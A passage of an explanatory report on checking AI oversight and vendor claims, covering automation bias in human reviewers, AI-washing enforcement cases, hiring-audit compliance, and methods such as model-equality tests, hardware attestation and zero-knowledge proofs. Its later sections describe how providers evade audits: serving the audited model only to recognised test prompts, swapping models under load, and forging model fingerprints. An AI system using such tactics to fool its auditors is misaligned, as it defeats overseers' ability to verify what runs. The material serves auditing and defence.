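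The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI's advice were not enough to protect them from its errors. The model's age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns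 against applying these numbers to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

Some researchers think that such experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of excessive trust in AI in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the effect used experts on tasks from their own field, and the evidence was much weaker in studies where such experts did trust AI too much. This is a good reason to run a seeded-error test with an office's own staff and real workload. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts reading mammograms, so expertise and a familiar task don't guarantee good review.

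Over-reliance on AI seems to vary by task, interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Offices can change some of these conditions, but obvious remedies may fail. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, because they overlooked fewer errors.

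### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He cites evidence suggesting that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. By promising that an official will check the results, an agency can get approval for an unreliable system that it would otherwise struggle to defend. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

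Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification. After adoption, the agency would track overrides.

The best reply to Green comes from cases where people and software worked well together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with child-protection teams in an American county. Teams of about five people decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen share of the 4,681 cases, they could also consult an algorithm that scored the risk that a child would later be removed from home from 1 to 20, though they were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children for whom the tool was available, although the teams did not investigate more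 families overall.

The teams did not simply follow the scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool helped them focus on facts it didn't contain, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This part of the evidence is weaker because they had to model that alternative. Letting the algorithm decide was not legally or practically possible.

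*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from an AI called AMIE. When the cardiologists oversaw AMIE's work, they identified most of the fabrications, and together they and AMIE made fewer errors overall.

These results count against the view that people generally can't oversee algorithms, but they support Green's demand for evidence in advance. The child-protection teams had information that the algorithm lacked, discussed each case together and were free to disagree. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors had none of these advantages when they signed PxDx denials. A law that requires only "human review" would treat the two alike.

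Defenders of oversight rules can also point out that a weak reviewer may be better than none. If an agency is going to use a system anyway, catching 40% of its errors helps, provided the reviewer doesn't add many new ones. Green objects that the promise of a reviewer may be what allows the agency to use the system at all. Who is right in a particular case depends partly on whether the agency would have gone ahead without that promise. Approval documents may show this, especially if officials accepted a known error rate because staff would check the results.

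### Records that make oversight checkable

An outsider can't reconstruct a reviewer's work afterwards if the organisation didn't record it. The table lists the minimum.

| Question | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Did reviewers see the evidence? | The recommendation as displayed, the software version and a log of the files they opened |
| Did they have time? | When they opened and closed each case, and how many reviewers were on duty |
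| Could they disagree? | Staff instructions, performance targets and any approval needed for an override |
| Did they disagree? | The recommendation and the final decision in separate fields, with reasons for changes |
| Did they catch errors? | Results of seeded-error tests and blind reviews, later outcomes, and appeals with their results |

It is easy to overlook the need to store the software's recommendation and the reviewer's decision in separate fields. If the software overwrites its recommendation when a reviewer changes it, nobody can later calculate an override rate. The office also has to keep the records long enough for outcomes to emerge. If it deletes them after 30 days, they will be gone when a tribunal overturns a benefit refusal a year later.

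Detailed logs let managers monitor their staff, and reviewers who know they are being timed may leave a case open to look careful. The office can reduce both problems by publishing monthly totals and showing individual logs only to an inspector. An outsider can usefully start by requesting one month's totals for cases, reviewer hours, overrides, appeals and successful appeals.

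## Checking what firms say about their products

Private companies don't have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so an outsider can't demand override totals from a software vendor or an insurer. But companies describe their products to customers, investors, staff and courts, and the descriptions don't always match.

### Evidence an outsider can get

| Source | What to look for | Main weakness |
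|---|---|---|
| Advertising and sales slides | The exact claim and its date, in a saved copy | They show what the firm said, not what the product does |
| Securities filings | A more careful version of the same claim, and the risks and costs the firm admits | Many private firms file little or nothing |
| Customer contracts | Promised performance, and what the customer gets if the product falls short | They are often confidential, so a customer has to share them |
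| Staff and contractor accounts | Who does the work when the software fails | One person may know only part of the operation or hold a grudge |
| Product tests | Results on cases with known answers | They rarely reveal whether a person or a program produced the answer |
| Court papers | Internal emails, figures and sworn testimony | A complaint gives only one side's allegations |

These sources are most useful together. Suppose a firm advertises that its software reads invoices "fully automatically". Its annual report lists contract labour as its largest cost, and its customer contract promises results within 24 hours, far longer than software should need to read an invoice. People may be typing in the figures, but the contractors might instead be salespeople, and the deadline might allow for outages. A checker could ask a former employee what the contractors do and why the deadline is so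 long.

Investors filed 51 AI-related securities class actions in the US in five years, and a significant majority alleged that a company had overstated or misrepresented its AI, according to Fortune (2026). The count doesn't show how many of these allegations were true. Investors in such cases normally can't demand internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the complaint, so their early court filings rely heavily on public statements and former employees.

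Competitors can help too, since they know the technology and have a reason to test a rival's claims. In the US they can challenge an advertisement before the National Advertising Division, an industry body whose decisions are public but not legally binding. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) lists faults that the Division has repeatedly found in AI advertising. Some companies market features they haven't released, and some demonstrations show performance that the product can't consistently deliver. Productivity claims may rest on users' impressions instead of measurements.

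### What vendors disclose when a customer asks

A government that is about to buy a product can ask the vendor for evidence. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, tries to standardise the questions with the FactSheets mentioned earlier. It requires a completed form from vendors that want to join.

Kuehnert and colleagues scored each answer in the 39 FactSheets from 1 to 3 for how much relevant information it gave. Two researchers scored the answers independently and then settled their disagreements. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and ten the middle one. Vendors typically wrote that a model had been trained on "tens of thousands of images" or "trained by customer staff". Even those with a middle score rarely explained which populations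 the data covered. For example, a tool that reviews building permits was trained on municipalities' past files, but the vendor didn't name the municipalities.

The answers about performance were no better. Of the 21 vendors that gave no results, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. None of the vendors that reported an evaluation had used a public dataset, so no customer could repeat the test. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't show how many mistakes the reports contain.

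The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, and a detailed answer can still be false. The coalition's own review mostly checks whether a form is complete. The 39 vendors chose to take part, so the results may not apply to vendors in general.

Vendors withhold details partly because they fear competitors and lack information about other companies' models. In interviews, they also called their prompts and methods trade secrets ("that's our edge," one explained). Small firms are especially cautious because they have few lawyers.

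These are fair reasons for not publishing a prompt or a list of training data. They are less convincing for error rates, because a vendor can describe a test and its result without revealing how the product works. A likelier obstacle is that an honest vendor who publishes a 12% error rate may look worse than a competitor who publishes nothing. Customers could remove that disadvantage by requiring every bidder to disclose its error rate.

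Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that FactSheets are better for starting a conversation than for evaluation. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone and recommend combining them with independent audits, pilots or tests. Even a vague answer can lead to a good question. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", so a city could ask who the reviewers are and how many results they changed last month. A city privacy specialist told the researchers that one vendor had been willing to fill in the form imperfectly because it trusted that the questions weren't a trap.

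This is sensible advice, but the study didn't measure whether conversations that began with a FactSheet produced more accurate information. A conversation also doesn't help outsiders unless somebody writes down the answers. The customer is best placed to insist on written answers before signing, when it can make them part of the contract.

### The reasonable-basis rule

American advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treats a claim without such a basis as deceptive even if nobody has proved it false. A vendor that advertises 95% accuracy with no evidence breaks this rule, even if a test a year later finds 96%.

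How much evidence a firm needs depends on the claim. The FTC considers what experts in the field would expect, what it would cost to test the product, and how much harm a false claim could do. If an advertisement cites a particular level of proof, such as "tests show 98% accuracy", the firm must have at least that proof. Vague praise such as "revolutionary" usually needs no evidence, because no test could contradict it.

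The rule makes work easier for the regulator, which can ask for the evidence instead of testing the product itself. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes recent FTC cases about false AI claims from those about unsupported ones. Fleischaker points out that the same rule protects businesses that buy AI products. A supplier that writes misleading sales material for another company can also be liable, even if it never speaks to the final customer.

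An outsider can ask a firm what evidence it had on the day it first published a claim. The firm may refuse to answer, but a regulator can compel it to. The FTC can issue a court-enforceable civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what firms tell investors, can issue subpoenas. It can also inspect registered investment advisers without suspecting them of wrongdoing. Criminal prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants.

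The public usually learns what these records contain from a complaint or a settlement. A complaint contains only allegations. In a settled order, the agency may state findings, but the firm often neither admits nor denies them, and no court has tested the evidence.

### Two investment advisers

The SEC's first AI-washing cases were against two small investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions. From 2019 to 2023, Delphia claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI "smarter" so it could predict which companies were "about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts".

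In March 2024 the SEC found that Delphia didn't have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it claimed, and that Global Predictions had also made false statements (SEC, 2024). Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

An outsider would have struggled to expose Delphia by testing its product, because a fund's returns don't show whether its managers used machine learning, a spreadsheet or their own judgement. Delphia also repeated its claim about machine learning in its SEC filings, so legal penalties for false filings don't make every filing reliable. The investigation had help from SEC staff who inspect investment firms and can examine how a firm picks its investments.

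### Nate's automatic shopping

Albert Saniger founded Nate, an app that was supposed to complete a purchase on any shopping site with a single tap. He told investors that AI did this "without human intervention", except in unusual cases. In April 2025 prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege in the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

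The most direct evidence in the indictment is an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees the figures were a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million, so investors' questions evidently didn't uncover the problem.

*The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds two allegations. The first is that Saniger quoted a "success" rate of 93% to 97%. If "success" meant that the customer received the goods, a call centre could achieve that rate with no automation. Investors needed to know the share of purchases completed without human intervention. The second is that the company gave priority to investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. An investor could have avoided this by ordering under a name the company didn't know, but even then a quick purchase wouldn't have shown whether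 software or a person made it.

Nate's contractors knew that people were doing the work. According to Fortune (2025), the technology news site The Information reported in 2022 that Nate used human labour instead of AI. The indictment came almost three years later.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports. The SEC has brought a parallel civil case. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described the case against Saniger as the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement, with pretrial motions due in September and a court conference set for 5 November. The detailed account of the dashboard and the call centre therefore remains an allegation.

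### Workado's 98%

Workado claimed that its program could distinguish human writing from AI-generated text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the company lacked reliable evidence for this figure. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, but customers used it for marketing texts. The FTC announced that independent testing found the program 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

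The 53% figure is damaging, but its meaning isn't entirely clear. The announcement refers to "general-purpose content", which could include human writing. The FTC's analysis refers only to the program's accuracy on *AI-generated* text. On that reading, the program missed 47% of AI texts, and the figure doesn't measure how often it mistook human writing for AI text.

Suppose a program for detecting AI-written text checks 100 AI texts and 100 human ones, and correctly flags 53 of the AI texts. If it also flags two human texts, 96% of its flags are right. If it flags 40 human texts, only 57% are. A buyer should ask how often the program misses AI text and how often it flags human text, and should ask for a test on the kind of writing they need to check.

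Because of the reasonable-basis rule, the FTC didn't have to resolve this. It alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it, and any one of these would have been enough. Workado settled, and the FTC later approved the final order 3-0. The company may advertise the accuracy of an AI detector only if it has reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This rule would be useful for other AI vendors too, because outsiders could then judge the test behind a claim.

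### The cases of 2026

In May 2026 the FTC announced a case involving Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster that had offered small businesses a service called Active Listening. The service was supposed to use AI to pick out likely customers from conversations near phones and other smart devices. According to the FTC, it used no voice data, and Cox and two marketing firms were instead reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

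Cox's sales slides had circulated well before that. Willison (2026), a technology blogger, recalls suggesting in September 2024 that "active listening" was an impressive name for ordinary ad targeting. The slides showed what Cox told its customers, but they were poor evidence that phones were listening, because a sales pitch can be false even when it makes the seller look bad. Some customers could have found a simpler reason for doubt in the locations of the people on their lists. Cox promised to reach people within 10 or 20 miles, but the FTC alleged that the names came from all over the country.

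The FTC finalized the settlement in August, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). Cox will pay $880,000 and the two marketing firms will pay $25,000 each, money the FTC intends to use for refunds. Cox admitted no wrongdoing and said its local marketing team had relied on a vendor's materials. The FTC separately accused the marketing firms of supplying those materials.

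Three other cases reached a settlement in 2026:

- The FTC announced on 27 January that it had resolved its case against Growth Cave over deceptive AI-related marketing, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026).
- Air AI allegedly misled small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators can't afford it and will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reports. This is less than 0.3% of the total.
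- GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people for an online marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), it claimed a waiting list of customers that didn't exist. The company and its founder agreed to a settlement in August without admitting the allegations, but it still needed a court's approval.

The SEC's complaint in the GenesisAI case is about revenue forecasts, the company's valuation and customer demand, and hardly involves the quality of any AI. An investor could have tested the claim about demand by asking to speak to a few people on the waiting list.

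These cases can't show how common false AI claims are, because regulators choose whom to investigate. A firm that no regulator has accused may just have escaped attention. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 that involved AI washing, a small number for such a large market. Regulators' priorities can also change. Mondaq reports that the FTC has instructions to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". So far this hasn't ended cases about simple deception.

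### New York's hiring-tool law

Legislators can also require firms to publish evidence before anyone complains. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

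The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but the law requires employers only to publish the ratio, not to reach 0.8. The audit doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees.

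Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 published audit reports in total.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An employer can conclude that its software merely assists recruiters and doesn't need an audit, and an outsider who finds no audit on its website can't tell whether one was required. The share of covered employers that published the required audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 did.

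New York's state comptroller found in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. The city had flagged one problem, while the state auditors identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, a website that promotes bias audits. The auditors didn't establish that these were violations, and one company could account for more than one instance. Still, the gap suggests that the city's checks missed a lot.

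The city had particular trouble finding violations where employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller's office that 100percentbronx (2025) republished. Complaints can't fill this gap, because a candidate who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain about a missing audit. The comptroller also criticised how the city handled the complaints it received. The city has since promised more proactive enforcement.

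A checker can start with the vendors instead of the employers. Companies that sell hiring software often name their customers in advertisements and case studies, and the web address of an online application form may identify the supplier. This produces a second list of employers to compare with the published audits. The list will include some that bought the software but never switched on its scoring feature, so the checker still has to ask each employer how it uses the product.

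### Automated moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on the same activity in two places, so outsiders can check one account against the other. When a platform removes or restricts a user's post, it has to explain why, and all but the smallest platforms must send that explanation to a public database. Each entry states whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision. Platforms also publish regular transparency reports that describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy.

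A checker can compare the share of automated decisions in a platform's database entries with the share in its report, for the same months and kinds of decision. If the entries list every removal as manual but the report attributes 60% of removals to software, at least one of them must be wrong, unless they count different things. For example, the report might include spam accounts that the entries leave out. Agreement between the two sources is only weak support for either, because the platform wrote both and may have repeated the same mistake.

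The largest platforms also have to report how many people they employ to moderate content in the EU's official languages, which allows another check on claims of manual review. Suppose a platform lists 900,000 manual decisions in a month and has 30 moderators, each with 120 working hours. They have 216,000 minutes between them, or about 14 seconds per decision. That might be enough to recognise obvious spam, but not to read a long post and consider its context. With 500 moderators, the average would be four minutes, and the claim of manual review would be plausible but unproven.

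## Confirming that the system tested is the system in use

An employer in New York can rely on a bias audit that is almost a year old, even if the vendor has retrained the hiring tool since. Every test has this weakness, because it covers only the system the tester reached on that day. An operator has four ways to make the system in daily use differ from the one tested. The examples are invented.

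- *Swapping the model.* A hospital tests a large language model that summarises patients' notes. On busy evenings, the supplier sends the notes to a smaller model that costs less to run.
- *Changing the settings.* A city tests a chatbot whose instructions tell it to quote the relevant rule. Somebody later deletes that line to make the answers shorter.
- *Updating the system.* An auditor approves a fraud model in March. The supplier retrains it in June and keeps the name.
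- *Treating testers differently.* A service recognises questions from a published test and sends them to the advertised model, while everyone else gets a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the last of these in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* as a way for a dishonest provider to pass an audit. They also point out that a provider may swap models simply to cope with heavy demand, which would make the hospital's test results equally useless.

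### Comparing a live service with a trusted copy

A chatbot's answer when asked which model it is provides only weak evidence. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the models typically named only a model family and a developer. Fewer than 5% of questions about details such as size got a reliable answer. A single line of hidden instructions ("You are LLaMA") often made other models give a false name.

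A statistical identity test compares answers from the system tested with answers from the system in use. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the checker needs many answers to tell whether the two systems match.

1. Get a trusted copy. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer's official service has to serve as the reference.
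2. Choose prompts and use the same settings for both systems, especially the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.
3. Send each prompt to both systems several times.
4. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ.
5. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two piles and measure again. Repeat this about a thousand times. If random piles rarely differ as much as the real sets did, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

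Suppose a checker asks the trusted copy and the live service to name a fruit 100 times each. The trusted copy answers "apple" 60 times and the live service 40 times. If the checker randomly shuffles the 200 answers into two piles of 100, the number of "apple" answers in the two piles will differ by 20 or more only about 0.7% of the time, so the difference between the systems is unlikely to be due to chance.

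Longer answers need a different measure. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. They then calculate

similarity within the copy's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

using averages over all pairs. The result should be close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution.

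In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied this test to 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the models Meta had released. The researchers had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so 31 unaltered services would have produced about 0.3 false alarms on average, and chance can't explain 11. Some of the other 20 may also have altered the model, because in simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services were tested and all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

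Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are out of date, since the models are old and the companies may have changed how they run them. The method still works on any service that returns text.

### Newer tests and their error rates

Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that some substitutions are very hard to detect from the text alone. Providers can save money by compressing a model, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely. Programs trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of its compressed version were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

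*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses more revealing questions than earlier tests, asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Each model reliably knows some of these facts and repeats the same mistakes on others, and this pattern helps identify it. The test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a provider, and it raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. In simulations, it detected 95% of services that replaced the model for only 15% of requests. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the researchers had recorded its reference answers.

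They then audited 28 live services on six platforms and flagged seven. The earlier 16 comparisons without a false alarm are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low, because a test with a 17% rate would still raise none in 16 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would flag about five of 28 honest services. The true rate may be far lower, but each of the seven flags needs a follow-up before it is treated as a case of substitution.

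Passing such a test is also weak evidence that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on companies that resell access to well-known models and found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from the official version. It warns that a pass applies only to the prompts tried and doesn't certify the whole service. A provider can also forge a fingerprint. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

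A checker can make evasion harder by writing new prompts that resemble real work, sending them from ordinary accounts and spreading them over several days. A single test, say at noon on a Sunday, would miss a supplier that switches models only on busy evenings.

### Why a difference need not mean deceit

Honest companies run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists differences in temperature, repetition penalties, default instructions and the software that runs the model, and notes that providers usually don't document these choices. In Gao's study, Perplexity's services failed every test, but the sample answers suggested that their output varied less than the original model's. A lower temperature could explain that even if Perplexity hadn't swapped the model.

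*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its own test, designed to detect swaps, reacts to other changes.

| What the provider changed | Share of tests that raised a flag |
|---|---|
| Used a different model | 78% |
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, much higher temperature | 30% |
| Same model, no randomness at all | 60% |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% |

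Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 services, of which 100 use a different model and 200 have changed only the reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The auditor should expect 78 flags from the first group and 122 from the second, so at most 39% of the flags would indicate a different model. Someone who accused every flagged provider of fraud would usually be wrong. But a hospital that tested a model at high effort has good reason to object if the supplier now runs the same model at low effort.

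One remedy is to compare the service with several legitimate set-ups and flag it only if it matches none. Gao and colleagues did this with two levels of numerical precision. If the service is flagged, the checker should ask the provider what it changed and repeat the performance test, because a statistical difference may have little practical effect. On programming tasks, Gao's measure of difference correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy.

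If no trusted copy exists, an auditor can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a low-cost way to do this using only the first token of each answer (a token is a word or part of a word). The auditor can save answers on the day of the audit and repeat the prompts every month. This can reveal a change since the audit, but not whether the service was already using a different model from the one audited that day.

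### Attestation: a signed statement from the hardware

When an office runs a program on its own computers, an inspector can calculate a hash of the program file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If it matches the hash of the tested file, the files are identical. But the inspector must examine the machine that runs the program, which is difficult when that machine is in a supplier's data centre. Attestation uses the machine's hardware, rather than an inspector, to check which program is running.

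1. An auditor examines the software and publishes its hash.
2. The supplier starts the software in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's administrators can't tamper with.
3. The processor measures the code and data as they load, by calculating their hash.
4. It signs the measurement with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
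5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the auditor's hash.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this to software that helps assess grant applications. The agency could keep the model secret, so applicants can't tailor their proposals to it, and still show that it used the approved version.

Attestation can cover the test as well. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs a safety test on a model inside protected hardware and ties the signed result to that exact model. The operator of a self-driving car could later prove in court that the audited model was driving at the time of an accident. The prototype was slow and expensive, largely because it ran on an ordinary processor rather than a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models.

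Newer GPUs have their own protected mode. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it adds less than 7% to the work of running a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) nevertheless describes protected hardware as impractical for large models because of memory limits and slow performance. The low overhead on GPUs removes much of the concern about speed, but models that need many chips are harder to protect.

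Few customers can get an attestation today. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell protected computing but don't offer it through their main AI model services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option. It estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years by adapting existing technology.

An attestation covers only what was measured. A hash of the program that leaves out the weights and instructions would stay the same if somebody replaced them. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the measurement covers the weights, settings and instructions, or that the measured program will not load any others. Even then, a matching hash is of little use unless someone independent has examined the software. The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys could leak or whose design could be flawed.

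### Zero-knowledge proofs: checking the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. After answering a prompt, the provider produces a mathematical proof that the committed model generated the answer. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer.

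Checking can take much less work than running the model. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and tests whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 75 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion for the full calculation by the standard method. A false *C* will almost certainly fail it, because the provider had to commit to *C* before learning *r*. Proofs for language models use more elaborate versions of this idea, which can also hide the matrices.

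Producing the proof is the slow part. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a later system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

Two systems released in November 2026 handle larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). Most of the FlashProve figures below are from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype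 for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the other system.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active per token | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Work compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
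| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because the systems ran on different GPUs and the researchers used different methods to measure the resources each model normally needs. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit open-weight models, whose weights are public anyway.

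Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. An office with 10,000 such requests a month could prove all of them for $640, or a random sample of 300 for about $19. The same cost per request would be too high for a chatbot with a billion users.

A checker who has a copy of the model can use *TOPLOC*, which needs less computation. The provider stores a 258-byte record for every 32 tokens, and the checker reruns the prompt and compares the result with the record. In its tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. It doesn't help customers of a closed model, because they have no copy to run.

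### What exactly the proofs cover

Anthropic writes that a provider could "prove that each response was produced by that model". FlashProve proves less than this by default. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, reports that a default proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as if it were complete. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choice of words and where the reply ends.

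Both systems also produce proofs about a modified model. Computers normally run language models with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of users. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so the researchers converted the models to whole numbers. For Sable's main test model, the converted version agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A proof therefore covers what customers receive only if the provider serves them the converted model.

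In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to solve this by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could get almost half of the calculation wrong and still pass every time. If at least half is wrong, each check has at most a 50% chance of missing it, and the chance that all 105 checks miss it is at most 1 in 2^105. Even if a cheat tries 2^64 times, the most Song assumes, the chance of passing at least once is only about 1 in 2^41. Lowering the tolerance from half to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights has taken 450 seconds of GPU time, so this approach is much further from practical use with large models.

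The programs that make and check the proofs can have faults too. Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

### From the right software to the right decision

A perfect proof would establish that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, but not that the output is accurate or safe. Rotterdam could have proved that its welfare model produced every score, including the discriminatory ones. A proof also does not establish that the input is correct or up to date, so a valid proof can accompany a refusal based on last year's income.

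Proofs and attestations also don't cover traffic that bypasses the system. A supplier could attach valid proofs to the auditor's requests and send everyone else's to another model. To detect this, the auditor needs a list of cases from a source other than the supplier, such as the office's payment records. The auditor picks 50 decisions at random after the office has made them and asks for the proof of each. If 10% of all decisions came from a different system and so have no valid proof, the chance that all 50 pass is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This works only if the office keeps every input and output.

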